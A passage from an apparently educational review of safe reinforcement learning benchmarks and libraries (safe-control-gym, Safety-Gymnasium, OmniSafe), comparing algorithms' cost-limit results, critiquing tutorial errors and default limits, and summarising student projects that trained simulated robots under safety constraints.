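$$c^j(x_i, u_i) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } i,$$

where $x_i$ is the state and $u_i$ the control input. A two-metre ceiling, for example, becomes $z_i - 2 \le 0$. A drone that spends 25 steps above the ceiling breaks this constraint 25 times, but it would meet a limit of 25 on average episodic cost. The environment reports violations, and it is up to the controller to prevent them.

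The word "cost" can confuse students moving between control engineering and reinforcement learning. In control engineering it usually means whatever the controller is trying to minimise. The cost in safe-control-gym follows this usage and is unrelated to the cost function of a CMDP. It measures how far the drone strays from its path and how far its thrust departs from a reference value, and the reward is this cost with a minus sign.

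The third addition is disturbances. A researcher can randomise the drone's mass or starting position, add noise to its sensors or motors, or push it with a simulated wind. The researcher can then test a controller whose equations are slightly wrong, as they would be for any real robot.

Yuan and colleagues tested GP-MPC, a controller that plans several steps ahead and corrects its model as it collects data. They gave it a starting model whose physical parameters were 150% too high. It reached its best performance with a tenth or less of the data that PPO and another standard learning algorithm needed. Before any training, it did as well as they did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience.

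GP-MPC also learned to satisfy the constraints on the cart and pole from far fewer examples than PPO with a safety layer, a trained filter that corrects dangerous actions. After training, the two violated the constraints about equally often. GP-MPC handled an unexpected pole length better than ordinary PPO did, but it handled noise in the controls no better.

Yuan and colleagues say that the model-based controller needs less data largely because it starts with a reasonable model. That is a good reason to use a model when one exists. But these systems have few moving parts and no unknown obstacles, so the results do not show how a model-based controller would do in a room full of hazards that it has to find with lidar.

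### What Safety-Gymnasium kept and added

Safety-Gymnasium is the closest of the three to the original. Ji and colleagues kept the Goal, Button and Push tasks, with their hazards, vases and other obstacles, and the environments still return a cost alongside the reward. They rewrote the code to use MuJoCo directly. Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* gives a one-line installation command.

The suite follows the interface of Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, but adds a cost to what `env.step(action)` returns. The call gives six values: the observation, reward, cost, two end-of-episode flags and `info`. One flag means that the task has ended, and the other that the episode has run out of time. Horizon Robotics had to work around the lack of this distinction in Safety Gym. A program written for ordinary Gymnasium expects five values and will usually stop with an error, which is safer for a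 beginner than silently ignoring the cost. Ji and colleagues supply wrappers that convert between the two formats.

Two robots join Point, Car and Doggo in the navigation tasks. Racecar steers with its front wheels like a real car, and Ant has four legs with two controls each. There are also new kinds of task:

- In the velocity tasks, simulated animals and humanoids earn reward for running fast but incur a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit.
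- In Circle, a robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle and incurs a cost for crossing the walls that cut off its sides.
- Camera tasks replace lidar with images, some with depth information. Their settings include a building site and a racetrack.
- Multi-agent tasks split one body between several agents. For example, one agent controls an Ant's front legs and another its back legs. They share a reward, but each has its own costs and limits.
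- A pair of robot hands throws and catches a ball, with a cost for bending a forefinger joint too far.

In the velocity tasks, the robot can measure its own speed, and the speed limit is fixed. In the Goal navigation task, by contrast, the hazards are in new places every episode, and the robot has to learn what its lidar readings mean before it can avoid them.

Ji and colleagues object to Safety Gym's indicator cost because it discards information. Nudging a vase, for example, incurs the same cost as sending it flying. They propose a cost that varies with the severity of the event, but they still define an indicator cost for the velocity, Circle and robot-hand tasks.

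Safety-Gymnasium also fixed a fault in Safety Gym's optional ray-traced lidar, which could miss low objects, and adjusted Point and Car to stop them from shaking too much. Tasks with the same names therefore differ slightly from their 2019 versions. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of 194.6 on DoggoButton2 in the new suite, compared with 311.9 in the older reference file, though differences in training could account for some of the gap.

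### A new score for cost

Ji and colleagues kept the limit of 25 and still divide each agent's return by PPO's return on the same task. But they divide cost by the limit, so a score of 1 is exactly at the limit and a score of 2 is double. CPO had a cost of 40.71 on CarGoal1, which gives 1.63. The 2019 formula would give

$$\frac{40.71 - 25}{58.91 - 25} = 0.46,$$

because PPO's cost was 58.91. The new score is easier to interpret, and it can't explode when PPO happens to meet the limit.

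More importantly, the results tables leave out the cost rate, the 2019 measure of safety during training. A separate chart shows how often episodes during training fell into bands such as "strongly unsafe", but it does not give the total cost. A student who reports only the scores in the newer tables is measuring the safety of the finished policy, as Gronauer did deliberately. Students can still calculate the cost rate from the training log.

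### Sixteen algorithms in 54 environments

Ji and colleagues used their SafePO library to run 16 algorithms, some of which ignore cost, across 40 navigation tasks, 6 velocity tasks and 8 multi-agent velocity tasks. Not every algorithm ran in every environment.

On the six single-agent velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's and its return was 45% lower. Meeting the cost limit of 25 already required a reduction of about 97%, because PPO's average cost on these tasks was about 742. The loss of return is hard to avoid, because the reward is for speed and the constraint is a speed limit. Most of the constrained algorithms had similar returns.

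Navigation results varied much more. The table shows on how many of the 20 level 1 navigation tasks and 6 velocity tasks each constrained algorithm finished within the limit. RCPO is another Lagrangian method. PCPO takes a step to increase reward and then moves the policy back towards the limit, while CUP and FOCOPS replace CPO's difficult calculations with ordinary gradient steps.

| Algorithm | Navigation tasks within limit (of 20) | Velocity tasks within limit (of 6) |
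|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
| CUP | 11 | 6 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 9 | 6 |
| PCPO | 9 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 |
| RCPO | 7 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 5 |

Of the 160 navigation results, 87 exceeded the limit. Algorithms that aim for the limit itself can be expected to exceed it slightly, but 32 results were more than double the limit, which is harder to excuse. Four of the 48 velocity results also exceeded the limit, although the paper's text says that all the algorithms stayed within it on those tasks. The worst of the four was TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, at 2.38 times the limit.

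PPO-Lagrangian led on navigation, but on 6 of the 14 tasks where it met the limit, its return was less than a tenth of PPO's. A robot can easily stay safe if it hardly attempts the task. On RacecarButton1, all eight algorithms exceeded the limit even though none earned more than 2% of PPO's return.

The opposite problem appears on PointPush1, where RCPO earned 5.3 times PPO's return while staying within the limit. PPO had barely learned the task. Its return was only 0.82, and dividing by such a small number produces large scores, so RCPO's score doesn't mean that caution made the robot better at pushing boxes. PPO is a convenient reference point, but an unconstrained agent could earn a higher return.

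Ji and colleagues found that PID control reduced the number of strongly unsafe episodes during training, which is consistent with Stooke and colleagues' argument for it. However, the final PID policies met the limit on fewer navigation tasks than the final PPO-Lagrangian policies.

Differences in settings may explain part of the scatter. Ji and colleagues list one main group of settings for each algorithm, with larger networks for Ant and Doggo, whereas Gronauer had to tune every task separately. Ji and colleagues also updated the single-agent Lagrange multipliers with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size. Gronauer had found that Adam made the cost oscillate more than plain gradient steps did.

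A Lagrangian method kept cost within the limit on seven of the eight multi-agent tasks, and a version of CPO did so on four. The Lagrangian method was often far more cautious than necessary. On six tasks its cost was below 1, and its return was 28% to 60% of the unconstrained method's.

### The same algorithm in different code

The three CPO results on CarGoal1 mentioned earlier come from a wider comparison in which Ji and colleagues ran different implementations of four algorithms on ten of their tasks. The table below shows the full results for CarGoal1. Each entry gives return relative to PPO, then cost relative to the limit. The results in the last column come from Gronauer's library for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, and from the original code for FOCOPS.

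| Algorithm | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | Other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.46 / 1.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.72 / 1.04 | 0.72 / 0.91 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.52 / 0.52 | not tested |
| FOCOPS | 0.52 / 0.93 | not tested | 0.79 / 2.45 |

FOCOPS met the limit in SafePO but reached almost two and a half times the limit in its original code. Someone who read only one of these results would misjudge how reliable the algorithm is. Implementations can also differ in return. On the Humanoid velocity task, CPO earned 71% of PPO's return in SafePO and 5% in Safety Starter Agents, and both versions were well within the limit.

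The study does not identify the cause of each gap. Implementations differ in many small ways that a paper may not mention. For example, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, OpenAI's version of PPO omits the observation and reward scaling that other versions include. Chance also affects the averages, because they come from only a few training runs. The two Lagrangian methods varied less on CarGoal1 than CPO and FOCOPS did.

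Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO performs at least as well as the other implementations. They summarise each implementation by dividing its average return by its average cost over the ten tasks, and SafePO has the highest ratio for all four algorithms. But an agent can raise this ratio by reducing its cost far below the limit, and a very low cost on one task can offset a violation on another in the average.

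SafePO's CPO met the limit on six of the ten tasks, while OpenAI's met it on three. For PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO's version met the limit on seven tasks and OpenAI's on eight. For TRPO-Lagrangian, SafePO's met it on five and OpenAI's on seven. Ray and colleagues proposed a rule that puts meeting the limit first, and under that rule SafePO's advantage over the 2019 code is clear only for CPO.

This makes it difficult for students to check their work against published scores. A CPO agent that ends up at twice the limit on CarGoal1 is within the published range, and the cause could be a bug or different settings. Running an established library on the same task, with the same settings and several seeds, gives a much better comparison.

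### Limitations and maintenance

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite can't cover every kind of safety constraint, particularly those that matter when people work alongside AI systems. They also warn that simulation results may not carry over to complex real-world applications, and suggest moving trained policies to physical robots as future work.

Development of Safety-Gymnasium has almost stopped, though the project has not been archived. Its latest release, version 1.2.0, was almost three years old in June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*. The most recent code upload listed by Ecosyste.ms dates from 27 February 2025. The Peking University group's GitHub page, PKU-Alignment, still featured the suite in July 2026, along with SafePO and OmniSafe, and listed 571 stars for it.

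The suite is in a better position than Safety Gym was at the same age, because MuJoCo is now free and its official Python package needs no separate compilation. Gymnasium is more likely than MuJoCo to cause trouble. One update moved the suite to Gymnasium 0.28.1, and Gymnasium has since passed version 1.0. A teacher planning a course around the suite should record the exact package versions that work and have students install those.

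## OmniSafe as an algorithm library and a tutorial

Safety-Gymnasium provides the tasks and measures the safety cost, but a student also needs an algorithm to train the robot. OmniSafe, from the same group at Peking University, provides about thirty algorithms and a tutorial on how they work. Ji, Zhou and colleagues introduced the library in a preprint called *OmniSafe* (2023) and published a revised version under the same title in the Journal of Machine Learning Research (2024).

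OmniSafe's *Introduction*, the front page of the tutorial, describes two obstacles for beginners: papers in the field use different symbols for the same quantities, and most of the algorithms have no public code.

### Algorithm families

The 2024 README for OmniSafe has a table of 32 constrained algorithms.

| Family | Where the training data come from | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | new episodes with the current policy | PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, FOCOPS | 13 |
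| Off-policy | new steps and stored steps from earlier policies | Lagrangian versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC | 6 |
| Model-based | real steps, used to learn a model for planning | SafeLOOP, CAPPETS | 4 |
| Offline | a fixed set of recordings | BCQ-Lagrangian, COptiDICE | 3 |
| Other formulations | new episodes of an altered problem | early termination, Sauté, Simmer | 6 |

Offline methods cause no new accidents during training, because the agent doesn't act until training is over. OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* also lists three methods based on control barrier functions, which control engineers use to keep a system inside a safe set of states.

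All these algorithms get their data through a component called an adapter. Smaller components called wrappers do routine jobs such as scaling the robot's actions or starting a new episode when one ends. A researcher who invents an algorithm can therefore reuse the code that runs the environment.

The adapter can also change the problem. In a CMDP, the agent's observations need not show how much cost it has already incurred. Sauté adds the remaining budget to the state, so a robot that has used 10 of its 25 unsafe steps can observe that it has 15 left. A researcher can switch between the two formulations by replacing the standard adapter with Sauté's. This design helps with teaching because it separates the safety problem from the method for solving it.

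### The tutorial

The developers wrote for three kinds of reader. Beginners, who need only basic linear algebra and probability, start with the mathematical fundamentals. Average users, who know ordinary reinforcement learning, can go straight to the classic constrained algorithms. Experts get a systematic overview and code they can extend.

All the lessons use the same notation, and they put theorems and proofs in blue boxes and implementations in green ones. The front page demonstrates the boxes with a theorem that bounds the difference in return between any two policies. This is a hard first example for someone who has just learned what a policy is, though a note on the page says not to worry if you don't understand it yet.

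The lesson on CPO, the method of Achiam and colleagues, pairs the mathematics with code effectively. The gradients $g$ and $b$ in the formulas become `grads` and `b_grads` in the code. The excess over the limit, $c$, becomes `ep_costs`, the logged episodic cost minus `cost_limit`. The code also shows that the limit applies to the undiscounted sum in the log, not to the discounted sum in OmniSafe's notation.

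Parts of the lesson are out of date, though. It gives two names for the function that shortens CPO's step, and the code printed for it refers to the policy network differently from the code before it. A beginner matching the lesson to the library could spend an afternoon sorting out these inconsistencies.

### The lesson on Lagrangian methods

The Lagrangian lesson in OmniSafe begins with the CMDP objective and adds a limit on how far each update can move the policy, as in TRPO. It then replaces the cost constraint with a Lagrangian penalty, written in the shorter form that omits the cost limit $d$.

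Contrary to the lesson, the solutions of the constrained and penalised problems do not in general converge as $\lambda$ increases. In the earlier example with two routes across a room, the penalised agent always takes the cost-free detour once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.08, and earns 6. The best policy under a cost limit of 25 earns 8. Raising the multiplier makes the agent more cautious, but the best constrained policy also solves the penalised problem only when the multiplier has the right value.

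The next step is the update of the multiplier. The lesson first states it as the problem of choosing $\lambda$ to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\big[J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)\big],$$

and then gives the standard rule, which raises $\lambda$ in proportion to $J_c - d$. The rule is correct but does not follow from the formula. A gradient step on the formula would instead give

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,\big(J_r + J_c - 2\lambda J_c\big),$$

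which contains the return but not the limit. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the cost cancels out completely, and any positive return would raise the penalty. The standard rule comes from the longer form of the objective, which includes $d$. A student who copies the final rule will be fine, but one who tries to derive it from the lesson will get stuck.

The lesson then turns to the program. PPOLag, the library's name for PPO-Lagrangian, extends the PPO class in the source code of OmniSafe, so a student who has read the PPO code has only a few new functions to learn. There are two more discrepancies to watch for:

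- The text puts the multiplier update after the policy updates, but the list of function calls puts it before them. If $\lambda$ rises from 0.50 to 0.85 after a bad batch, the order determines which value the agent uses when it learns from that batch.
- The lesson subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Algorithms*, a reference page for programmers, shows that the code also divides the result by $1+\lambda$.

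The developers list four drawbacks of the method: it needs different settings for different tasks, it doesn't necessarily work on every task, its cost overshoots, and it can't easily handle several costs at once. They also warn that a high starting multiplier or learning rate can reduce the return, while low values can lead to constraint violations.

These warnings are more accurate than the "quick fact" at the top of the lesson that the method turns an unsafe algorithm into a safe one. In the benchmark results on OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit of 25 on five of eight navigation tasks, though by less than one unsafe step on PointGoal1.

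### Training CPO in four lines

The CPO lesson includes this program:

```python
import omnisafe
env_id = 'SafetyPointGoal1-v0'
agent = omnisafe.Agent('CPO', env_id)
agent.learn()
```

(The version on the tutorial's front page creates an environment object first and passes that to the agent.)

The low entry cost is a real achievement, given how much work CPO takes to write from scratch. The student chooses an algorithm and a task, and the software settles several questions about safety:

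- **The cost function.** Safety-Gymnasium defines which events are unsafe and how much each one costs.
- **The limit.** The program loads $d$ from a settings file.
- **The type of constraint.** CPO limits the average episodic cost, not the cost of each episode or of the worst episodes.
- **The evaluation.** The program stops after training, so the student sees only the averages that the library logs along the way.

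The lesson also has a longer program for students who want to customise the run. Its six settings, none of which concerns safety, cover the number of training steps, the batch size, two kinds of parallel computing and two logging options.

With OmniSafe's published settings, CPO had an average return of 20.46 on this task and an average cost of 28.84, above the limit of 25. The tutorial's first example will therefore probably produce an agent that exceeds its limit. CPO also exceeded the limit on the other seven navigation tasks but met it on all six velocity tasks. Yet the CPO lesson states that the method can keep an agent within its constraints throughout training. A student who never chose a limit has little reason to compare the agent's cost with the limit.

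OmniSafe's tutorial does discuss CPO's weaknesses elsewhere. Its lesson on FOCOPS, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, gives CPO's sampling and approximation errors as the reason for developing a new method.

The 2024 paper by Ji and colleagues extends the short program with a command to evaluate the agent, but the example tests only one episode, which is far too few to check a limit on average cost. If a robot's unsafe steps all occur in one episode out of ten, a one-episode test would report a cost of zero nine times out of ten.

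A student who checks an agent's cost but not its return may mistake an agent that hasn't learned the task for a successful one. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* describes agents that stayed safe on the Humanoid running task after a million training steps. The developers suspected that the agents had not yet learned to run, so they trained them for three million steps and reported those results instead.

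### The default limits

The settings loader in OmniSafe's source code (2023) reads one file for each algorithm. Each file has a block of defaults and can have a block for a particular task that overrides the defaults. The limit could therefore vary by task, but in the published benchmarks it varies only by algorithm family. OmniSafe's *Offline Algorithms* and *Model-based Algorithms* give the limits for the last two rows of this table.

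| Algorithms | Tasks | Benchmark limit |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy, including early termination, Sauté and Simmer | six velocity tasks; Goal and Button at levels 1 and 2, with Point and Car | 25 |
| Off-policy | six velocity tasks; Goal1 and Circle1, with Point and Car | 25 |
| Offline | CarCircle1, among others | 25 |
| Model-based | PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 | 1 |

The on-policy and off-policy benchmark scripts set the algorithms, tasks and random seeds, but not the limit. The developers report that all of these benchmark results used a limit of 25, so that number evidently comes from the default settings.

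On PointGoal1, the benchmark allows CPO an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode and SafeLOOP only one. SafeLOOP still beat CPO on both measures, with a return of 22.94 and a cost of 0.04. SafeLOOP plans ahead with a model, so this is not an even comparison of algorithms, but it does show that the task can be done without averaging 25 unsafe steps. A student who sees the same limit of 25 on every page of on-policy results could easily think the task requires it.

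Checking another library might not reveal the mistake. SafePO, the sister library of OmniSafe, also uses 25 in its own lesson on Lagrangian methods.

Finding the setting also takes some effort. It is in the `lagrange_cfgs` group for PPOLag but in `algo_cfgs` for CPO. The CPO lesson's list of settings omits it, even though the code a few paragraphs earlier uses it. The Lagrangian lesson lists it as the "tolerance of constraint violation", which is misleading because an agent with a cost of 20 under a limit of 25 has not violated its constraint.

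The 2023 loader checks that the discount factors lie between 0 and 1 and that the batch size is a positive whole number, but it does not check the cost limit. A limit of 2,000 would pass these checks, even though it would have no effect on training with an indicator cost and episodes of 1,000 steps.

Fortunately, a teacher can fix most of this with one extra line. To train CPO with a limit of 10, the student passes these custom settings to the agent:

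```python
custom_cfgs = {'algo_cfgs': {'cost_limit': 10.0}}
agent = omnisafe.Agent('CPO', env_id, custom_cfgs=custom_cfgs)
```

If students have to write the number down, an instructor can at least ask them to defend it. Students can also define their own costs, since OmniSafe has step-by-step guides to adding custom environments.

### Tested code and repeatable runs

OmniSafe's developers test individual parts of the code automatically and report checking the algorithms against the original papers' results on Safety Gym and the velocity tasks. Their published comparison with two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, covers seven ordinary algorithms that ignore cost. OmniSafe's PPO had the highest return of the three on four of the six velocity tasks and the lowest on HalfCheetah. Stable-Baselines3 used different settings for each task, while OmniSafe used the same settings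 throughout.

This is good evidence that the underlying PPO works, but not that the multiplier update, which matters most here, is correct. A program could run PPO perfectly and still get that update wrong. For the constrained algorithms, a student has to rely on the developers' report and the published results.

Those results are useful for checking a run. The benchmark scripts specify five random seeds, and the developers recommend training the on-policy algorithms on a CPU instead of a GPU to match the results most closely. Published figures can change, however, so students should record which version of the library they used. For example, the TRPO version of Sauté has a return of 1.89 on CarGoal1 in the preprint by Ji and colleagues and 16.67 on the website, with the same limit and number of training steps.

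OmniSafe is much easier to install than the 2019 code. It needs Python 3.8 or later and PyTorch. The developers test it on Linux and support recent Macs, but don't officially support Windows. Two online notebooks introduce the library and its command-line tool. PKU-Alignment's GitHub page listed about 1,100 stars for OmniSafe in July 2026, roughly twice as many as for Safety-Gymnasium. Students have also used its tools, for example in the robot recordings on Carleton College's *Videos* page.

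For a course, these benefits outweigh the problem with the defaults if the teacher makes the limit part of the assignment. Without a library, students would spend most of their time debugging. But the developers also present OmniSafe as a step towards standardising the field, and a standard library spreads its default limit along with its code.

### How prominent the other formulations are

OmniSafe usefully covers more than limits on average cost. Besides Sauté, it includes early termination, which stops an episode when its cost reaches the limit, and Simmer, which extends Sauté by changing the budget during training. All three appear in the main benchmark tables beside CPO and the Lagrangian methods, so a student can compare their results without running anything.

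On PointGoal2, all four versions of Sauté and Simmer met the limit, with costs between 12 and 19, while CPO had a cost of 40.84. But none of the four had a return above 1.7, so they seldom reached a goal. The TRPO version of early termination did better, with a return of 8.62. An early-termination agent had the highest return of all the constrained methods on six of the eight navigation tasks.

On PointGoal2 and three other tasks, however, both early-termination agents had a cost of exactly 25.00 in every test, because the software stopped the robot each time it reached the limit. The agents had learned to collect reward before the cut-off rather than to avoid reaching it. On a real robot, this method would need an emergency stop that detects every unsafe event.

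The introductory material gives these alternatives much less space than the benchmarks do. They share the last row of the README's algorithm table, under the heading "Other Formulation MDP". The tutorial's front page doesn't mention them, and its example program trains CPO. The Lagrangian lesson opens with the statement that safe reinforcement learning mainly solves the CMDP problem. A beginner who follows the suggested route will therefore learn to enforce a limit on average cost well before learning that other kinds of limit exist.

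## What students have implemented and measured with these suites

The fullest public account of students using OmniSafe is *Safety First*, by Bradie, Haas and colleagues at Carleton College, a liberal arts college in Minnesota. In winter 2024, six computer science undergraduates there spent ten weeks training two simulated robots for their final-year project. The paper describes their experiments and results, including the runs that failed.

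Their adviser, Anna Rafferty, introduced the problem with the example of a robot learning to load a dishwasher. Stacking plates leaves them dirty, but dropping them from a height breaks them and could hurt someone. In her brief, in Carleton College's *2023–24 Projects*, she let the group decide how much to rely on existing libraries and how much to program themselves, and told them to think about where such methods would suit real deployment. Students did not need a prior course in machine learning.

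### Two robots and eight algorithms

The group picked two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with different definitions of safety. In SafetyHumanoidVelocity-v1, a humanoid runs under a speed limit, and in SafetyCarGoal2-v0, the Car robot drives to goals among hazards and vases.

They ran PPO and TRPO without constraints, and three constrained versions of each: Lagrangian, Simmer, and a combination of the two. Simmer builds on Sauté, in which the agent observes its remaining cost budget, $z$. This starts at the limit $d$, and after a step with cost $c$ it becomes

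$$z \leftarrow \frac{z - c}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $d = 25$ and $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a safe first step raises $z$ to 25.25 and an unsafe one lowers it to 24.24. Dividing by $\gamma_c$ allows for the fact that later costs count for less. Once $z$ is negative, the agent receives a fixed penalty instead of its reward. Simmer starts training with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the target, because agents under Sauté tended to spend the whole budget early on.

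Most of the first runs used a limit of 25 and lasted 10,000 epochs. In each epoch, the agent collected 1,024 steps of experience before a round of updates. Many of these runs used a single random seed to save computing time, so small differences between them mean little.

On the humanoid task, unconstrained PPO reached a return of nearly 7,000 at an average cost of about 800. With a cost limit of 100, the constrained versions of PPO reached about 6,000 at far lower cost. PPO-Lagrangian's cost and return oscillated, as the simple model of the multiplier predicts, while Simmer's were steadier.

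On this task, TRPO's cost stayed below 25 without any constraint because the robot had not learned to run fast enough to exceed the speed limit. TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier therefore never rose, and the two algorithms behaved almost identically. When the students gave TRPO more data per update, its return and cost both rose sharply.

### The car that barely moved

The car was much harder to train under a cost limit. Without constraints, PPO earned a return of about 25 and TRPO about 18, both at an average cost of about 200. An agent had to cut that cost by almost 90% to meet the limit of 25. The constrained agents still exceeded the limit, and their returns were low or negative, which means that some of them drove away from the goals.

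One of the group's recordings on Carleton College's website shows a car that hardly moves. The students' explanation is that they had set the safety budget far too low, so the agent treated everything as too dangerous. Training it for longer did not help much. (The heading above the video names PPO-Lagrangian, but the description is of a Simmer agent.)

They then tried limits of 25, 50, 100 and 150 on four of the algorithms. The table shows whether the car earned a reliably positive return.

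| Algorithm | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | no | no | yes | yes |
| PPO-Simmer | yes | yes | no | yes |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | no | yes | yes | yes |
| TRPO-Simmer | no | no | no | mostly |

Looser limits generally brought higher returns, but there were exceptions. PPO-Simmer succeeded with limits of 25 and 50 but failed with a limit of 100, where its cost stayed below 10, so it wasn't using the extra allowance. TRPO-Simmer's cost settled at around 50 whatever the limit. I suspect the first exception was due to chance, since I see no obvious reason for a higher limit to hurt. The second looks more like a fault in the method or its settings.

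The students also suspected that the penalty was growing before the car had learned anything useful. With the cost limit at 100, they compared OmniSafe's default learning rate for the multiplier, 0.035, with 0.0035 and 0.00035. Both lower rates gave higher returns and still brought the cost down to the limit by the end of training, and the lowest did best.

The students describe this as giving the agent a "training period" in which early risks go largely unpunished. This is a sensible way to get a good final policy in a simulator, but it is the opposite of safe exploration. Ray and colleagues' cost rate would have included the car's early accidents, whereas the students judged their agents mainly by the later part of each run.

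The resulting car was one of their best, though it drives off the map near the end of its recording. The task assigns costs only for hazards and vases, so leaving the map adds no cost.

### Longer epochs

The most helpful change was to the epoch length, not to a safety setting. An episode of the car task lasts 1,000 steps, so the original epoch of 1,024 steps contained one full episode and a few steps of the next. The agent was therefore updating its policy using data from a single room layout. The students raised the epoch to 20,000 steps and cut the number of epochs to 500, which kept total training at about 10 million steps.

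Under a limit of 100, the car's returns changed as follows.

| Algorithm | 1,024 steps per epoch | 20,000 steps per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | under 5 | 10 |
| PPO-Simmer | not reliably above 0 | above 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | under 5 | 10 to 25 |
| TRPO-Simmer | below 0 | close to 15 |

Bradie and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms' costs did not increase. They preferred this fix to raising the cost limit because it needs less tuning per task and avoids the ethical problem of deciding to tolerate more harm.

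If episodes are independent, averaging over 20 of them makes the random error in an estimate of a policy's performance about 4.5 times smaller than it would be with one episode. The original researchers had already used batches of 30,000 steps for the Point and Car robots in their 2019 experiments, so the students had rediscovered an existing practice.

The Lagrangian methods may have improved for a second reason, which the paper does not discuss. The multiplier changes once per epoch, so cutting 10,000 epochs to 500 also cuts the number of multiplier updates by a factor of 20. This slows the growth of the penalty, much as a lower learning rate does. Some of the benefit of longer epochs may therefore come from the same "training period". This can't explain all of the improvement, because the Simmer agents, which have no multiplier, improved too. Running the long epochs with a multiplier learning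 rate 20 times higher would help to separate the two effects.

On the humanoid task, the students also varied how far the policy could move in each update. Large moves gave the worst returns for both PPO and TRPO. TRPO did better with a limit below the default, probably because small updates are safer when each one relies on little data.

### What the students wrote and what they took as given

OmniSafe provided most of the algorithms, the connection to the tasks, and the link to a logging service. The students wrote their experiment scripts, packaged the software so it would run the same way on different machines, and added two algorithms to their own copy of the library, almost certainly the Lagrangian–Simmer combinations. They spent the rest of the project changing settings and explaining the results, such as why a car did not move under a limit of 25. Most of the project's educational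 value lies in this work, because it probably teaches students not to take that limit for granted.

In their paper, the students distinguished constraints that should hold with probability one, such as keeping a Mars rover intact, from constraints that need only hold on average, such as keeping a vehicle near its best speed. They also pointed out that a robot may have to choose between two unsafe actions and will need some ranking of harms. They concluded that anyone building a safe policy has to "establish and justify their acceptable costs", but they justified their own limits of 100 and 150 only by showing that the car could learn under them.

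The students questioned the cost function in their discussion, but every run used the costs that came with Safety-Gymnasium. They interpreted hazards as dangers to the car and vases as things the car might damage, but they never weighted the two differently or tried counting another event as unsafe. They wanted to build environments with moving obstacles, where standing still could also be harmful, but ran out of time and computing power.

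### Other projects that use Safety-Gymnasium

*Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Sauer, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, compared OmniSafe's versions of CPO, PPO and PPO-Lagrangian with SEditor, in which a second policy edits the first one's actions to make them safer. Sauer ended each episode at the first unsafe event, with a cost of 1. The average episodic cost is therefore the probability of a crash, which is much easier to interpret than an average of 25 unsafe steps.

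Sauer set the limit at 0.394 to match earlier work. If $p$ is the chance of a crash on each step and an episode can last $T$ steps, the chance of crashing at some point is

$$1 - (1-p)^T.$$

For $T = 1{,}000$, a limit of 0.394 corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.0005, or one crash in 2,000 steps. That rate is much lower than the usual 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, but it still allows the robot to crash in about two episodes out of five. Sauer acknowledges that this is not safe in any general sense.

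The thesis also counts every crash during 10 million steps of training, averaged here over five seeds.

| Task | CPO | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SEditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 2,992 | 6,638 | 5,873 | 4,699 |
| PointGoal2 | 4,357 | 4,720 | 16,326 | 5,482 |
| CarGoal1 | 3,078 | 6,152 | 6,134 | 4,905 |
| PointPush1 | 2,604 | 3,234 | 2,637 | 4,328 |

CPO crashed least on every task, and SEditor often ended with returns 20% to 30% higher than the others. Surprisingly, PPO-Lagrangian was no safer overall than ordinary PPO. Sauer suggests that ending the episode after a crash already discourages crashing, because the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. That seems right to me, and it means the rule change removed much of the conflict between reward and safety that the original task was meant to create. The thesis is therefore better evidence about learning to avoid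 a single episode-ending crash than about meeting a limit on average cost.

Sauer had searched for good settings for up to 96 hours per algorithm and task, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain these results. Two other algorithms did not run on Safety-Gymnasium because they need to fit a model of the environment, and the fitting failed on the lidar readings, most of which are zero at any moment.

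In *Training-Time Safety Dynamics for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Gymnasium*, Al-Obaidi (2026), at Carleton University in Canada, asked whether final average cost is enough to describe an agent's safety. Al-Obaidi trained PPO, PPO with a fixed penalty and PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1. The measurements included the worst cost rates during training, how long unsafe streaks lasted, and how soon each agent first met its limit.

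The fixed penalty gave the safest final agent but significantly reduced its reward. PPO-Lagrangian kept its reward but was barely safer than plain PPO at the end, and its worst periods during training were worse. Al-Obaidi concluded that the ranking of algorithms can depend on the measure used. The result conflicts with the lesson that adjustable penalties are simply better than fixed ones, though a longer follow-up run suggested that PPO-Lagrangian had needed more training time.

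In *High-performance Safe RL Benchmarking*, a master's project at Eindhoven University of Technology, the student's task is to improve the suite itself by rebuilding Safety-Gymnasium environments in Brax, a faster physics simulator, and implementing popular safe algorithms there. Success is measured by how useful the new environments are and how much computation they need. One of the supervisors, Thiago Simão, also co-wrote *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão), the short version of a master's thesis on training constrained agents in easier, safer settings first. Student work on constrained reinforcement learning can evidently come from a supervisor's research as well as from a course.

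### Exercises with shields and energy limits

Several universities teach safety in reinforcement learning without a cost budget, often using a shield instead. According to Utrecht University's *Lecture 4*, a shield checks whether an action will inevitably lead to a violation later, and one common type lets the agent choose only safe actions. Building a shield requires a formal statement of what is unsafe and a simplified model of the environment.

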